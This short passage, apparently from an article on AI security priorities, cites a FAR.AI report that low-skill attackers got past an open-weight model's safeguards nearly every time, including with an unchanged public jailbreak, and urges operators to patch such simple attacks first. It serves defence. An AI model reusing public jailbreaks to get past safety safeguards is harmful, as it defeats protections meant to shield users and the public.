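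Elaborate attacks can also distract developers from simple ones. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98 to 100 percent of the time in every field tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. An operator serving that model should deal with the public jailbreak before paying anyone to attack the model's embeddings.
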